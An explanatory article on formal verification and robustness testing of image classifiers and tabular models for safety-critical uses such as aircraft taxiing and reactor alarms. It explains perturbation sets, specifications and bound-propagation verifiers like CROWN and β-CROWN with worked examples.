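# Formal Verification and Robustness Testing of Image and Tabular Models in Safety-Critical Use

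## What is being checked, and how does a proof differ from a test?

Formal verification of a machine-learning model means trying to prove mathematically that the model gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated set. Robustness testing means searching for inputs that produce an unacceptable output. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power already apply formal verification to conventional software. Over the past decade, researchers have extended it to trained models that industry would like to use where errors can injure people. These include image classifiers, which assign a grid of pixel values to a class, and tabular models, which take a row of named features, such as sensor readings or medical record entries, and return a class or a number.

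Airbus is developing image classifiers for the taxi phase of a flight, when pilots manage the flight plan and the aircraft while watching for objects on the tarmac. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) examines a prototype that assigns a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels to one of four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person, or "negative" (no object). The most dangerous error is to classify an image of a person as "negative". Dusk could cause this error by making the camera's images noisier, low sun by shifting their brightness, and haze by flattening their contrast.

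In a tabular example, *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0* (Sudarshan and Seider, 2024) compares eight types of model as the core of an alarm system for simulated stirred-tank chemical reactors. Each model takes process variables, such as temperature and concentration, and predicts the probability that the process will move from its present state into an unsafe or unreliable one. The dangerous output is a low probability when the reactor is about to overheat, because no alarm would sound. A temperature sensor that has drifted and reads a few degrees low could cause this error, as could a new feedstock that reacts faster at the same readings. Rare accidents leave very little data, so Sudarshan and Seider generated their data by simulation. Any condition the simulation omits is therefore missing from both the training and test data.

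Dusk, haze and a drifting sensor are operating conditions, the circumstances in which people use the model. The declared range of conditions in which a system has to work is its operational design domain, a term that came from the car industry and has spread to aviation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) framework, under which a developer must define such a domain for the machine-learned part of a system, and that domain guides data selection and collection. An operational design domain is defined in terms of weather, light and equipment, but a model takes only numbers as input, so a proof about it can only concern sets of numbers.

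### What the models compute

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every value from the layer before by a fixed weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative:

v = max(0, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + b)

The replacement step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and a network built this way is a ReLU network. The last layer leaves the replacement out and gives one score per class, and the highest score decides the class. Training sets the weights and biases. After that the network is an ordinary program made of multiplications, additions and comparisons, and Urban (2024), in *Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, writes out a small one in exactly that form. It has two inputs, here a and b, and its first layer computes

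max(0, −0.31a + 0.99b − 0.63) and max(0, −1.25a − 0.64b + 1.88).

With a = 1 and b = 1, the two sums are 0.05 and −0.01, so the layer outputs 0.05 and 0. If b drops to 0.9, the sums become −0.049 and 0.054, so the first unit turns off and the second turns on. The network is a linear formula in its inputs as long as the same units stay on, but a different linear formula applies when a unit switches. The Airbus prototype has roughly 8,000 ReLU units, so two images that look alike to a person can fall under different formulas.

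A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about single features that ends in a fixed answer, called a leaf. For example, an alarm tree might return a risk of 0.9 if the temperature is above 90 °C, 0.6 if it is not but the pressure is above 6 bar, and 0.1 otherwise. Each leaf corresponds to a box-shaped piece of the input space. The boxes cover the whole space without overlapping, and the output is constant inside each one. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) presents a verifier that uses this partition. A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest averages their outputs, while a gradient-boosted model adds them up, with each new tree trained to correct the errors of those before it. Ensembles matter in this field because, as Sudarshan and Seider note from earlier benchmark studies, gradient boosting often equals or beats deep neural networks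 on tabular data and needs less computing.

Developers usually judge either type of model by its accuracy on a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. The Airbus prototype classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, or 85.3 per cent. This figure supports an estimate for future images only if they come from the same mixture of scenes, cameras and weather as the test images, and a change in operating conditions changes that mixture. Even when the mixture stays the same, the figure is an average. It does not show whether the model would correctly classify any particular image outside the 1,342, and there are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible images of this size at 256 grey levels per pixel.

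A neural network can give a wrong output for an input that differs only slightly from one it handles correctly. Such inputs are called adversarial inputs, and they make gaps between tests a risk. In much of engineering these gaps are harmless. For example, a beam that has carried ten tonnes and twenty will carry fifteen. But an image classifier may misclassify an image almost identical to a test image that counted towards the 85.3 per cent.

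### Specifications

To prove anything, an engineer first has to state it. A specification consists of an input set X and a condition ψ on the output. The model f meets the specification if

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

Some authors call the two parts precondition and postcondition. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) gives the example of a network that steers a vehicle. The precondition describes the situations in which an obstacle is close, and the postcondition rules out the action that would cause a collision. The verdict on such a specification is all or nothing, so a slightly unsafe action and a disastrous one count as the same violation. The paper aims to ease this limitation.

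Most research has gone into one specification, local robustness. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write it, for a given input x and a number ε, as

for every x′: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x).

The double bars stand for a distance, usually the largest change in any single value. The perturbation radius, ε, caps that change. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, an ε of 0.05 lets each pixel independently become lighter or darker by up to 0.05. The input set is a box with the original image at its centre. For a 32 by 32 image, that box has 2¹⁰²⁴ corners, more than 10³⁰⁸, so nobody can test even the corners one by one.

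The formula compares the model's output for an image with its outputs for nearby images, without checking whether any of them are correct. If the prototype returns "negative" for an image of a person and for everything within ε of that image, it is locally robust there but wrong throughout. Elboher and colleagues therefore ran their checks only around the 1,145 images that the prototype had classified correctly. Local robustness also concerns one image at a time, so a proof for one frame of a taxiing video does not carry over to the next. Alberti and colleagues explain that local robustness is popular because it is often impossible to write down what a model should do with inputs such as images. No one has a formula for "the set of all images that contain a person", but a box around a given photograph is easy to define.

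Each sensor reading has a physical meaning, so engineers can state requirements over a whole region of the input space without reference to any recorded example. One such requirement is "If the intruder is far away, do not advise a turn." The standard example comes from an experimental neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property requires the network's score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. This is weaker than the plain-language requirement because it limits one score without comparing it with the scores for turning. But if the property holds, it holds for every encounter in the region, including those that no one has flown or simulated.

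Monotonicity is a requirement on the direction in which an output moves. A model f is monotonic in feature i if

for every x and x′ that agree in all other features: if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

For the reactor, this could mean that the predicted risk must not fall when the temperature rises and everything else stays the same. Regulation imposes such rules in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026). The property involves pairs of inputs, so a verifier has to analyze two runs of the model at once. The same paper shows that this is still no harder in principle than certifying robustness, and that the same solvers can do both.

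Developers can also push a network towards monotonicity during training by penalising it wherever an output falls when it should rise, but the penalty guarantees nothing beyond the data it is applied to. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) therefore combines the penalty with a verifier. If the trained network fails verification, developers increase the penalty and retrain until it passes. An engineer still has to judge whether the requirement suits the plant. If a reactor can also go wrong by running too cold, requiring that predicted risk never fall as the temperature rises is a mistake, and a proof would show only that the network meets the wrong requirement.

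### Proofs, counterexamples and clean tests

A verifier is a program that takes a model and a specification and searches for a violation, meaning an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the specification. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. Papers often label a proof UNSAT ("unsatisfiable") and a counterexample SAT ("satisfiable"), because the condition the verifier tries to satisfy describes a violation. The result is undecided if the verifier runs out of time or memory, or if its approximations are too coarse to give an answer. Elboher and colleagues allowed 22,500 seconds (just over six hours) for a single query and recorded "unknown" when the time ran out.

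The toy alarm tree illustrates how a proof differs from a test. The specification "whenever the temperature is above 90 °C, the risk is at least 0.5" covers inputs that all reach a single leaf with value 0.9, so checking that leaf proves the specification for infinitely many combinations of temperature and pressure. A tester who tries 91, 95 and 120 °C confirms it only for those three inputs. The specification "whenever the pressure is above 6 bar, the risk is at least 0.7" is false, because the tree gives a risk of 0.6 at 80 °C and 7 bar. Either a verifier or a tester can refute it by finding that one input.

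An ensemble of hundreds of trees has too many combinations of leaves to inspect. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) point out in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case. Their program, Veritas, returns lower and upper limits when it cannot find the exact answer. Suppose the requirement is a risk of at least 0.5, and Veritas finds only that the lowest risk in the input set lies between 0.45 and 0.6. The specification is then undecided. If the range were 0.55 to 0.6, the lower limit would prove that the specification holds.

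A test run either finds a failure or finds none. A failure inside the input set is as conclusive as a verifier's counterexample, because anyone can run the model on that input and check the output. The annual competition for network verifiers relies on this. When two tools disagree, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, since it can produce the offending input. A test that finds no failure does not rule out failures on untried inputs, so it is closer to the verdict "undecided" than to a proof, although a well-designed test can still justify a statistical estimate of how common failures are.

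A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every specification it accepts. Safety depends on soundness, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "undecided" to everything is sound. The difficulty is in staying sound while deciding as many specifications as possible. *NNV* (2020) presents a verification tool for neural networks that offers both exact and approximate methods. The exact methods compute precisely which outputs the input set can lead to, and they are sound and complete. The approximate methods compute a larger set that is sure to contain all those outputs. If the larger set contains no bad outputs, the specification is proved. If it contains some, they may be real or may come from the approximation, and the method cannot distinguish the two cases, so it is sound but not complete.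 Even a complete verifier returns "undecided" if it reaches the user's time limit before it finishes.

### History

Interest in checking neural networks is old, but it became an active field after machine-learning researchers described adversarial examples in image classifiers in 2013 and 2014. Earlier verification attempts used general-purpose logic solvers, which were practical only for very small networks with a single hidden layer, according to *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The first verifiers to handle much larger networks appeared in 2017. One of them, Reluplex, extended the simplex algorithm, a method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU units. Verifiers for tree ensembles followed within a few years, and *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) surveys methods for neural networks, support vector machines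 and tree ensembles. The verification competition began in 2020 and has taken place every year since, with its seventh edition in Lisbon in July 2026.

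## How is a change in operating conditions turned into a set of inputs?

An operational design domain might include "haze with visibility down to 800 metres". Before a proof can start, someone has to describe mathematically the set of pixel arrays that such haze can produce. The proof holds for the set as described, and the verifier cannot check whether that description matches real haze.

### The pixel ball

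The usual choice is the local-robustness box, also called a pixel ball, in which each pixel's value may change independently by up to ε. Nearly every verifier accepts it, and an engineer can specify it without knowing anything about the camera or the weather.

A pixel ball describes electronic sensor noise fairly well, because that noise disturbs each pixel separately. Most operating conditions change the pixels together, and by large amounts. In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of change on small classifiers of German speed-limit signs. For each image they found the smallest ε and the smallest amount of haze that caused an error, on a haze scale from 0 (the original image) to 1 (a solid block of haze colour). On one image, classifier 1A failed at an ε of 0.002 and classifier 1B at 0.006, which makes 1B look more robust. But 1A withstood haze up to 0.623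 and 1B only up to 0.525. On another image both failed at an ε of 0.002, yet 1A withstood twice as much haze. These cases were selected from a run on 30 images, so they show that the two rankings can differ but not how often.

Enlarging the ball to include hazy images does not help. White haze at strength 0.6 moves a black pixel by 0.6. In a ball of that radius, every pixel can reach any value between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever its original value, so the ball contains a faint picture of every other road sign. No classifier can correctly give all the images in the ball the same label. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) likewise object that a ball large enough to hold a night-driving image also holds images that no camera can form.

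### Brightness, contrast and haze

The alternative is to describe the physical change itself. For a pixel value x, three common formulas are

brightness: x + b, with b between −β and β

contrast: μ + c(x − μ), with c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ

haze: (1 − h)x + hF, with h between 0 and some limit p.

Elboher and colleagues used the brightness and contrast formulas on the Airbus taxiing classifier, with μ fixed at a mean pixel value of 0.2585. If μ is zero, the contrast formula reduces to c·x. The haze formula, in which F is the haze colour, comes from Paterson and colleagues. It is the contrast formula with μ = F and c = 1 − h, so this kind of haze reduces contrast by moving every pixel towards the haze colour. The formula applies the same haze density across the whole image, whereas real haze hides distant objects more than near ones.

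Small choices in a formula change the set of inputs, such as whether it limits pixel values to the range [0, 1]. Under the contrast formula with c = 1.5, a pixel of 0.9 becomes 1.22, which is brighter than white, whereas a real sensor saturates at 1. An engineer can reproduce the saturation with two ReLU steps, since clipping a value y to [0, 1] is the same as computing 1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, y)).

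A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A brightness change adds the same number b, between −0.1 and 0.1 in this example, to every value, so the images it produces form a line segment in 3,072-dimensional space. This segment is a diagonal of the smallest pixel ball around the original that contains it, which has an ε of 0.1 and lets all 3,072 values vary independently. The ball also contains images that neither a change of light nor noise from a working camera would produce, such as one whose pixels alternate like a chessboard between 0.1 too bright and 0.1 too dark, and another in which red rises wherever blue falls.

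If a verifier proves the whole ball safe, the brightness change is safe too, because every brightened image lies in the ball. If it finds a counterexample, that image may be one that brightening can't produce, such as the chessboard, and the engineer has learned little about brightness. In general, when the input set is larger than what the operating condition can produce, a proof still holds for the condition, but a counterexample may be an input that never occurs under it. When the set is smaller, the counterexamples are real, but a proof misses cases. A set can also include some impossible inputs while leaving out some possible ones.

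### An extra layer in front of the network

Most verifiers accept a box of inputs (a separate range for each input value) and a network built from standard layers, so they cannot take "all brightness changes up to 0.1" directly. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019) solves this by adding a layer before the network to compute the changed image. The verifier then works on the extended network, whose input is the amount of change. The method covers hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation.

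Elboher and colleagues model a change in brightness with an extra layer that takes the original pixels and an offset b as inputs and adds b to every pixel. If the pixels are fixed and only b varies, the query covers brightness alone. If the pixels can also vary within a small ball, one query covers both brightness and noise, which is closer to what happens at dusk.

For a change in contrast, the only input is c. The layer multiplies c by x − μ and adds μ, so a pixel value of 0.5 gives c a weight of 0.2415. The image is therefore part of the network, and each image needs its own network. Noise cannot be added in the same way, because x would also be unknown, and the product of two unknowns is not linear.

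*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) shows that one unknown can work well in an industrial system, an infrared wildfire detector from Elbit Systems that examines pairs of 25 by 25 pixel frames taken from the air. An extra layer multiplies a fire pattern by a strength s between 1 and 2 and adds it to a recorded background. The specification requires that the detector's score never fall below its value at s = 1. The verifier settled all 2,011 queries, each within about five minutes. It proved 1,134 and found counterexamples for the other 877, in which a stronger fire got a lower score. A pixel ball could not have expressed this requirement, because it does not distinguish a stronger fire from other pixel changes of the same size.

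### Blur, rotation and camera motion

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

x′ᵢⱼ = Σ αₖₗ xᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ, where the weights αₖₗ add up to 1.

Paterson and colleagues take the weights from a bell curve that widens as the blur gets stronger. A blur of fixed width is an ordinary linear layer, but if the width is unknown, the weights vary nonlinearly with it.

Refaeli and colleagues used a small neural network to model differences between sensors. An early fire is smaller than one pixel, and the optics spread its energy over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels in a pattern that differs slightly between manufactured units. Four numbers describe the blurred fire: two for its position within the pixel, one for the blur width and one for intensity. The manufacturer's blur function is a nonlinear simulation that verifiers cannot process, so the team trained the network to imitate it and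 placed the network in front of the detector. The imitation error stayed below the sensor's own noise on training and validation samples. Nobody has proved that it does so between those samples, and verifying the blur network remains future work.

The queries also became much harder. With a four-hour limit per query, the verifier proved 548, found counterexamples for 212 and ran out of time on 1,251. (These counts total 2,011, although the description of the experiment gives 1,698 blur queries.) The queries had only four unknowns, compared with 1,250 pixel values in an input, so having few unknowns does not guarantee an easy proof.

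Rotation involves a curve even though it has only one unknown, the angle θ. To find the new value at position (i, j), measured from the centre of the image, software rotates the position back to

u = i cos θ + j sin θ, v = −i sin θ + j cos θ.

This point usually falls between pixels, so the software averages the nearest ones by closeness, a step called bilinear interpolation:

p(θ) = Σ xₖₗ · max(0, 1 − |u − k|) · max(0, 1 − |v − l|).

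As the rotation angle θ grows, the point (u, v) moves along an arc and the pixel value p(θ) follows a curve. The curve can have a kink wherever the point crosses into a new group of pixels, as *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) explains. Computing the exact set of rotated images is intractable, so the verifier must use a simpler set that encloses it.

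Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe a way to build this enclosure, developed at Airbus and the French research laboratory ONERA with runway detection in mind. For each pixel they look for two straight lines, one below the curve and one above it:

aθ + b ≤ p(θ) ≤ a′θ + b′.

The method computes the pixel's value at a few angles and fits a line that stays just below those points. Between the points, the line may rise above the pixel's actual value. To correct for this, the method calculates a limit on how fast the gap between the value and the line can change, then lowers the line by the largest shortfall that limit allows. Suppose the gap is 0.02 in the middle of a one-degree interval and cannot change by more than 0.05 per degree. At either end of the interval, half a degree away, the gap could have shrunk by 0.025, to −0.005, so lowering the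 line by 0.005 makes it a true lower bound on that interval.

The space between the lines contains images that no rotation produces, and these extra images can make a proof fail. Engineers exclude more of them by dividing the range of angles into slices and proving each slice separately. Cohen and colleagues tested 100 handwritten digits rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction. The network classified 98 of them correctly when upright. With six-degree slices they proved 86 of these robust, and with one-degree slices they proved all 98. The network was therefore correct on the other 12 throughout the range, and the six-degree proofs failed on them because the enclosure was too loose.

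A cruder enclosure gives each pixel a fixed lower and upper limit, like two horizontal lines. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) takes this approach and also has to split the range into slices, which can be extremely thin. On small colour photographs turned by up to ten degrees, Cohen and colleagues needed slices of 0.0125 degrees with sloping lines, while a tool with fixed limits needed slices of 0.0002 degrees to prove about the same share of images. Both methods still took about one second per image.

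Camera motion adds a problem because near objects move across the image faster than distant ones and can hide them. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) starts from a three-dimensional model of the scene made of many soft-edged blobs. For a continuous range of camera positions, it computes lower and upper limits on each pixel's value that are guaranteed to hold for every view in the range. Where the motion leaves it unclear which blob is in front, the method has to allow for several orders, which widens the limits.

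The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2026 verification competition also uses pixel limits. Its networks sort indoor objects into 20 classes from colour images of 32 by 56 pixels, computed from a dense scan of a room. Ladner and colleagues give examples in which the camera moves 0.00001 metres or turns 0.00025 degrees. The motion has one unknown, but the benchmark gives the verifier only the lowest and highest values for each pixel's three colour channels, so the resulting box has 5,376 unknowns.

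A distance of 0.00001 metres is ten micrometres, less than the width of a human hair. If the camera's view is 56 degrees wide, each column of the image spans about one degree, and a turn of 0.00025 degrees shifts the scene by one four-thousandth of a pixel. Ordinary vibration moves a robot's camera much further. An engineer can therefore learn almost nothing from one such proof about how firmly to mount the camera, although the benchmark is still useful for comparing verifiers.

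To support a realistic tolerance, the engineer would have to combine many proofs covering adjacent ranges. Each proof covers 0.00002 metres, counting both directions, so one centimetre of travel needs 500 proofs, and one degree of turn needs 2,000. The rotation results suggest that this many proofs is feasible when each slice takes little computation, since a range of 20 degrees took 100,000 slices of 0.0002 degrees. But each slice needs its own pixel limits, and any gap between slices leaves camera positions unchecked.

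### Sets produced by a generative model

Nobody has a usable formula for a dirty windscreen or for the difference between two hospitals' scanners. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) replaces the formula with a generative model, a network G that has learned from examples how a change alters images. G takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, and returns an altered image. The input set is

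S(x) = { G(x, z) : ‖z − z₀‖ ≤ r },

where z₀ stands for a typical version of the change and r limits the departure from it. Since G is itself a network, engineers can join it to the front of the classifier and verify the two as one.

The distribution-shift benchmark in the competition does this for handwritten digits, using a generator that has learned to slant them. It has 792 inputs, 784 for the fixed image and eight for the latent code. Slanting, or shearing, has a simple exact formula, so an engineer could check how closely the generator matches the real change. An engineer could not make that check for the windscreen or the scanner, where a generator would be most useful.

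Some generators build the whole image instead of altering a recorded one. Ladner and colleagues describe another benchmark that joins such a generator to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined model takes four inputs, which are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof can then cover a continuous range of positions on the taxiway and isn't tied to one photograph.

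Latent numbers have no units, so a radius r cannot be converted into grams of dirt or metres of visibility. The generator may also miss real cases, such as dirt heavier than any in its training data, and produce images that never occur in practice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the quality of the specification depends on how well the generator captures the real change, and recommends that people review both the generated changes and the counterexamples.

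Artificial images that pass a visual review may still be poor test inputs. Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard formula for fog before settling on blends of clear and foggy frames from a driving simulator. The formula reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well in the road area, with an R² of 0.848 (1 would be a perfect match). But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so its errors on the formula's images would have been poor evidence of how it handles fog. Engineers who use a formula or a generator therefore also need to compare the network's outputs on artificial and real examples.

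### Rows of a table

For a sensor reading, the natural set of inputs is the interval defined by the accuracy on the sensor's data sheet. If a thermometer is accurate to within 0.5 °C, a reading of 88.0 °C means the true temperature could be anywhere from 87.5 to 88.5 °C. Each column needs its own interval width, because a single ε would assume the same error for precise and imprecise instruments.

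Errors in a series of readings can be independent or shared. A benchmark from the aerospace company Collins checks networks that use 400 to 800 input values to estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component. In its robustness specifications, between 2 and 16 of the inputs can change by 5 to 40 per cent, which suits isolated bad readings. A drifting sensor shifts all its readings in the same direction, so they are better described by xₜ + d for a constant offset or xₜ + d·t for one that grows with time t. Both have one unknown, d, and can be encoded with the same kind of extra layer as brightness.

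Categorical features need different treatment. A hospital ward usually enters a model as a group of columns, with a 1 for the patient's ward and a 0 for each of the others. A box that lets these columns vary between 0 and 1 includes impossible inputs, such as a patient who is half in surgery and half in intensive care. The engineer can avoid this by giving the verifier a separate box for each ward. If several categorical features can vary, each combination needs its own box, so five features with ten categories each would need 100,000 boxes.

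When a value can be missing, the input set must include whatever the software puts in the empty cell. If the software writes −1 for a blood test that nobody took, the set needs −1 as a separate point, because an interval from −1 up to the normal range would include meaningless results. If the software fills in an average, the set must include that average. To show whether the missing test could have changed the model's answer, the set must cover the full range of plausible results.

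Columns also depend on one another. Some of these dependencies are linear constraints, such as "the day's lowest heart rate is at most its highest". *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports 31 linear constraints among the 186 features of an intensive-care dataset, and 360 among the 756 features of a network-traffic dataset. A credit-scoring dataset in the same collection has nine nonlinear constraints.

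A row of data might record a speed of 20 m/s, a time of 10 s and a distance of 200 m, where distance equals speed times time. Letting each value vary by 10 per cent gives a box with speeds from 18 to 22 m/s, times from 9 to 11 s and distances from 180 to 220 m. The box contains the row (22, 11, 180), which is impossible because a vehicle travelling at 22 m/s for 11 s covers 242 m. It also leaves out the correct row, (22, 11, 242). A counterexample found in this box may therefore be impossible, and a proof over the box does not cover some cases that can occur.

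The remedy is to let only speed s and time t vary and compute the distance in an extra layer. The product s·t is not linear, so a verifier limited to linear constraints has to enclose it between linear bounds, much as it does for a rotation. Within this range, the distance is never below 9s + 18t − 162 or 11s + 22t − 242, and never above 9s + 22t − 198 or 11s + 18t − 198. At 20 m/s and 10 s, these bounds put the distance between 198 and 202 m, compared with 180 to 220 m in the plain box. If a separate instrument measures the distance with its own error, real rows will deviate slightly from s·t, and the set has to allow for that error.

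Until 2026 the competition's standard specification format, VNN-LIB, could not express linear arithmetic constraints, so engineers had to build them into the network. Version 2.0 can express both these constraints and nonlinear operations, but someone still has to know which constraints the inputs must satisfy. One power-grid benchmark in the competition varies the electrical loads in a way that its proposers say does not exactly match physical laws, so a counterexample there may describe a grid that cannot exist.

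Leaving out the constraints makes a proof harder to obtain, but a proof over a box that contains every valid row is still correct. In testing, however, an attack that ignores the constraints may search rows that an input check would reject, and Simonetto and colleagues found that such attacks make models look more robust than they are.

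## How does a verifier prove something about a neural network over a whole set of inputs?

A verifier first reduces the specification to a question about one number. If a classifier must answer "person" for every image in an input set, the verifier subtracts another class's score from the score for "person" and tries to prove that the difference stays above zero. The Airbus taxiing classifier has four classes, so each image gives three differences to check. The subtraction can be treated as a final layer of the network, so the verifier always has to show that an output y is positive for every x in the input set X.

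Finding the exact minimum of y is hard, but a verifier often does not need it. If the verifier can prove that y never falls below some number L, called a lower bound, then the specification holds whenever L is positive. Most of the methods below are ways to raise L with an acceptable amount of computation.

A very small network is enough to show how they work. It has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

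y = 0.2 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The specification is y > 0, which a person can check by hand in this example. When x is negative, both units output 0 and y is 0.2. When x is positive, y is 0.2 + 2x − x, or 0.2 + x. The smallest value of y is therefore 0.2, so the specification is true. A network with thousands of units has too many such cases to list.

### Interval bounds

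Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, computes a range for each unit from the previous layer's ranges. In the example, 2x lies between −2 and 2, so ReLU(2x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The lowest y that these ranges allow is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8, so the result is undecided.

The calculation is sound because each range contains every value that can occur, but it is loose because it treats the two units as independent. It combines the lowest value of ReLU(2x), which occurs only when x is zero or less, with the highest value of ReLU(x), which occurs only when x is 1. This looseness builds up in a deep network because each layer combines ranges that are already too wide.

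### Linear bounds

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds a network's output with a linear formula in the inputs. The formula includes how each unit depends on the inputs, so dependencies that interval bounds lose can cancel out.

The difficulty is the ReLU. Suppose its input z lies between l and u. If l is zero or more, the unit simply outputs z, and if u is zero or less, it outputs 0. Both cases are linear and need no approximation. If l is below zero and u is above it, the unit is undecided (papers say "unstable"), and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

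αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from (l, 0) to (u, u). It lies above the graph everywhere in between, and the gap is largest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). The lower line, αz, is a valid bound for any α from 0 to 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

To find a lower bound on y, CROWN replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line. In the example, ReLU(2x) becomes 2αx and ReLU(x) becomes (x + 1)/2:

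y ≥ 0.2 + 2αx − (x + 1)/2 = −0.3 + (2α − 0.5)x.

Over the range from −1 to 1, the smallest value of the right-hand side is −0.3 − |2α − 0.5|. The best choice is α = 0.25, which gives y ≥ −0.3. This bound is better than −0.8 because both lines depend on the same x and their slopes cancel. It is still 0.5 below the true minimum, which equals the upper line's error at x = 0, where the line's value is 0.5 and ReLU(x) is 0.

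In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces the last layer of ReLUs with lines, substitutes the formulas for their inputs, and repeats this until only the network's own inputs remain. The result has the form

y ≥ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + c.

The smallest value of this formula over a pixel ball with radius ε is its value at the original image minus ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|), which takes almost no time to compute. The method also needs the bounds l and u for every undecided ReLU, which it finds by running the same calculation on each unit in the earlier layers as if that unit were the output.

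Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but some bounds are much tighter than others. In the example, α = 0 gives −0.8 and α = 1 gives −1.8, which is worse than the interval bound. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) points out that every line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 is as tight a lower line as an undecided ReLU allows, and that tighter lines can produce a looser bound on the output. Choosing α for each unit separately can therefore give a poor output bound.

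*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) chooses the slopes with the same kind of gradient method that trains networks. Its method, α-CROWN, computes how the final bound would change if each slope α changed slightly, adjusts all the slopes, and repeats. The bound is sound whenever the method stops. The method also suits graphics processors, which can perform many of these calculations at once.

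Earlier verifiers often used linear programming, which finds the smallest value of a linear formula under linear constraints. The constraints for an undecided ReLU are that its output is at least 0, at least z, and at most the upper line. In the example, this also gives −0.3. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Beta-CROWN* that the best slopes always give the same bound as the linear program if both methods use the same l and u. Also tuning the slopes used to compute l and u can give a better bound than a linear program with fixed l and u.

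Like other approximate methods, linear bounds can prove a specification but cannot refute it. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses them because exact methods quickly become intractable for realistic networks. In the example, no choice of lines gives a better bound than −0.3, so the verifier has to divide the problem.

### Branch and bound over ReLU states

Both units in the example switch at x = 0, so the verifier splits the problem there. When x ≤ 0, both units are off and y is exactly 0.2. When x ≥ 0, both are on and y is 0.2 + x, which is at least 0.2. Neither half has an undecided ReLU, so the verifier no longer needs the upper line, which introduced an error of 0.5. The lower bound for the whole range is the smaller of the two results, 0.2, which proves the specification.

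Branch and bound repeats this step as needed. The verifier computes a lower bound, and if the bound is not positive, it picks an undecided ReLU and creates two branches, one with the unit on and one with it off. It closes every branch whose bound is positive and splits the others again. If a branch has no undecided ReLUs left, the network is a single linear formula there. The verifier can then find the exact minimum, which either closes the branch or gives a counterexample.

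Each split adds a condition to its branch, such as z ≥ 0. In the example, this condition halves the range of x. In an image classifier, z depends on many pixels, so the condition cuts the box of allowed pixel values at an angle, and the remaining region is no longer a box. Plain CROWN still computes its bounds over the whole box, including the part that the condition excludes.

CROWN can fail to close a branch that no input can reach. Suppose the verifier has split both units separately and reaches the branch with ReLU(2x) on and ReLU(x) off. This branch requires 2x ≥ 0 and x < 0, which no input satisfies. CROWN sets y = 0.2 + 2x and minimizes this over the whole range from −1 to 1, which gives −1.8. No ReLU is left to split, so the branch never closes. Xu and colleagues used a linear-programming solver in such cases.

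Wang and colleagues built the conditions into the bound itself. For the condition 2x ≥ 0, their method, β-CROWN, subtracts β · 2x from the formula, where β is any number that is zero or more. For inputs that satisfy the condition, the subtraction can only lower the value, so a lower bound on the new formula is also a lower bound on y in that branch:

y ≥ 0.2 + 2x − 2βx.

At β = 1 the terms in x cancel, the bound is 0.2, and the branch closes. In larger networks the method uses gradients to tune the βs along with the αs. When a branch's conditions contradict each other, the bound can rise without limit, and the verifier then drops the branch. Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN with branch and bound is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

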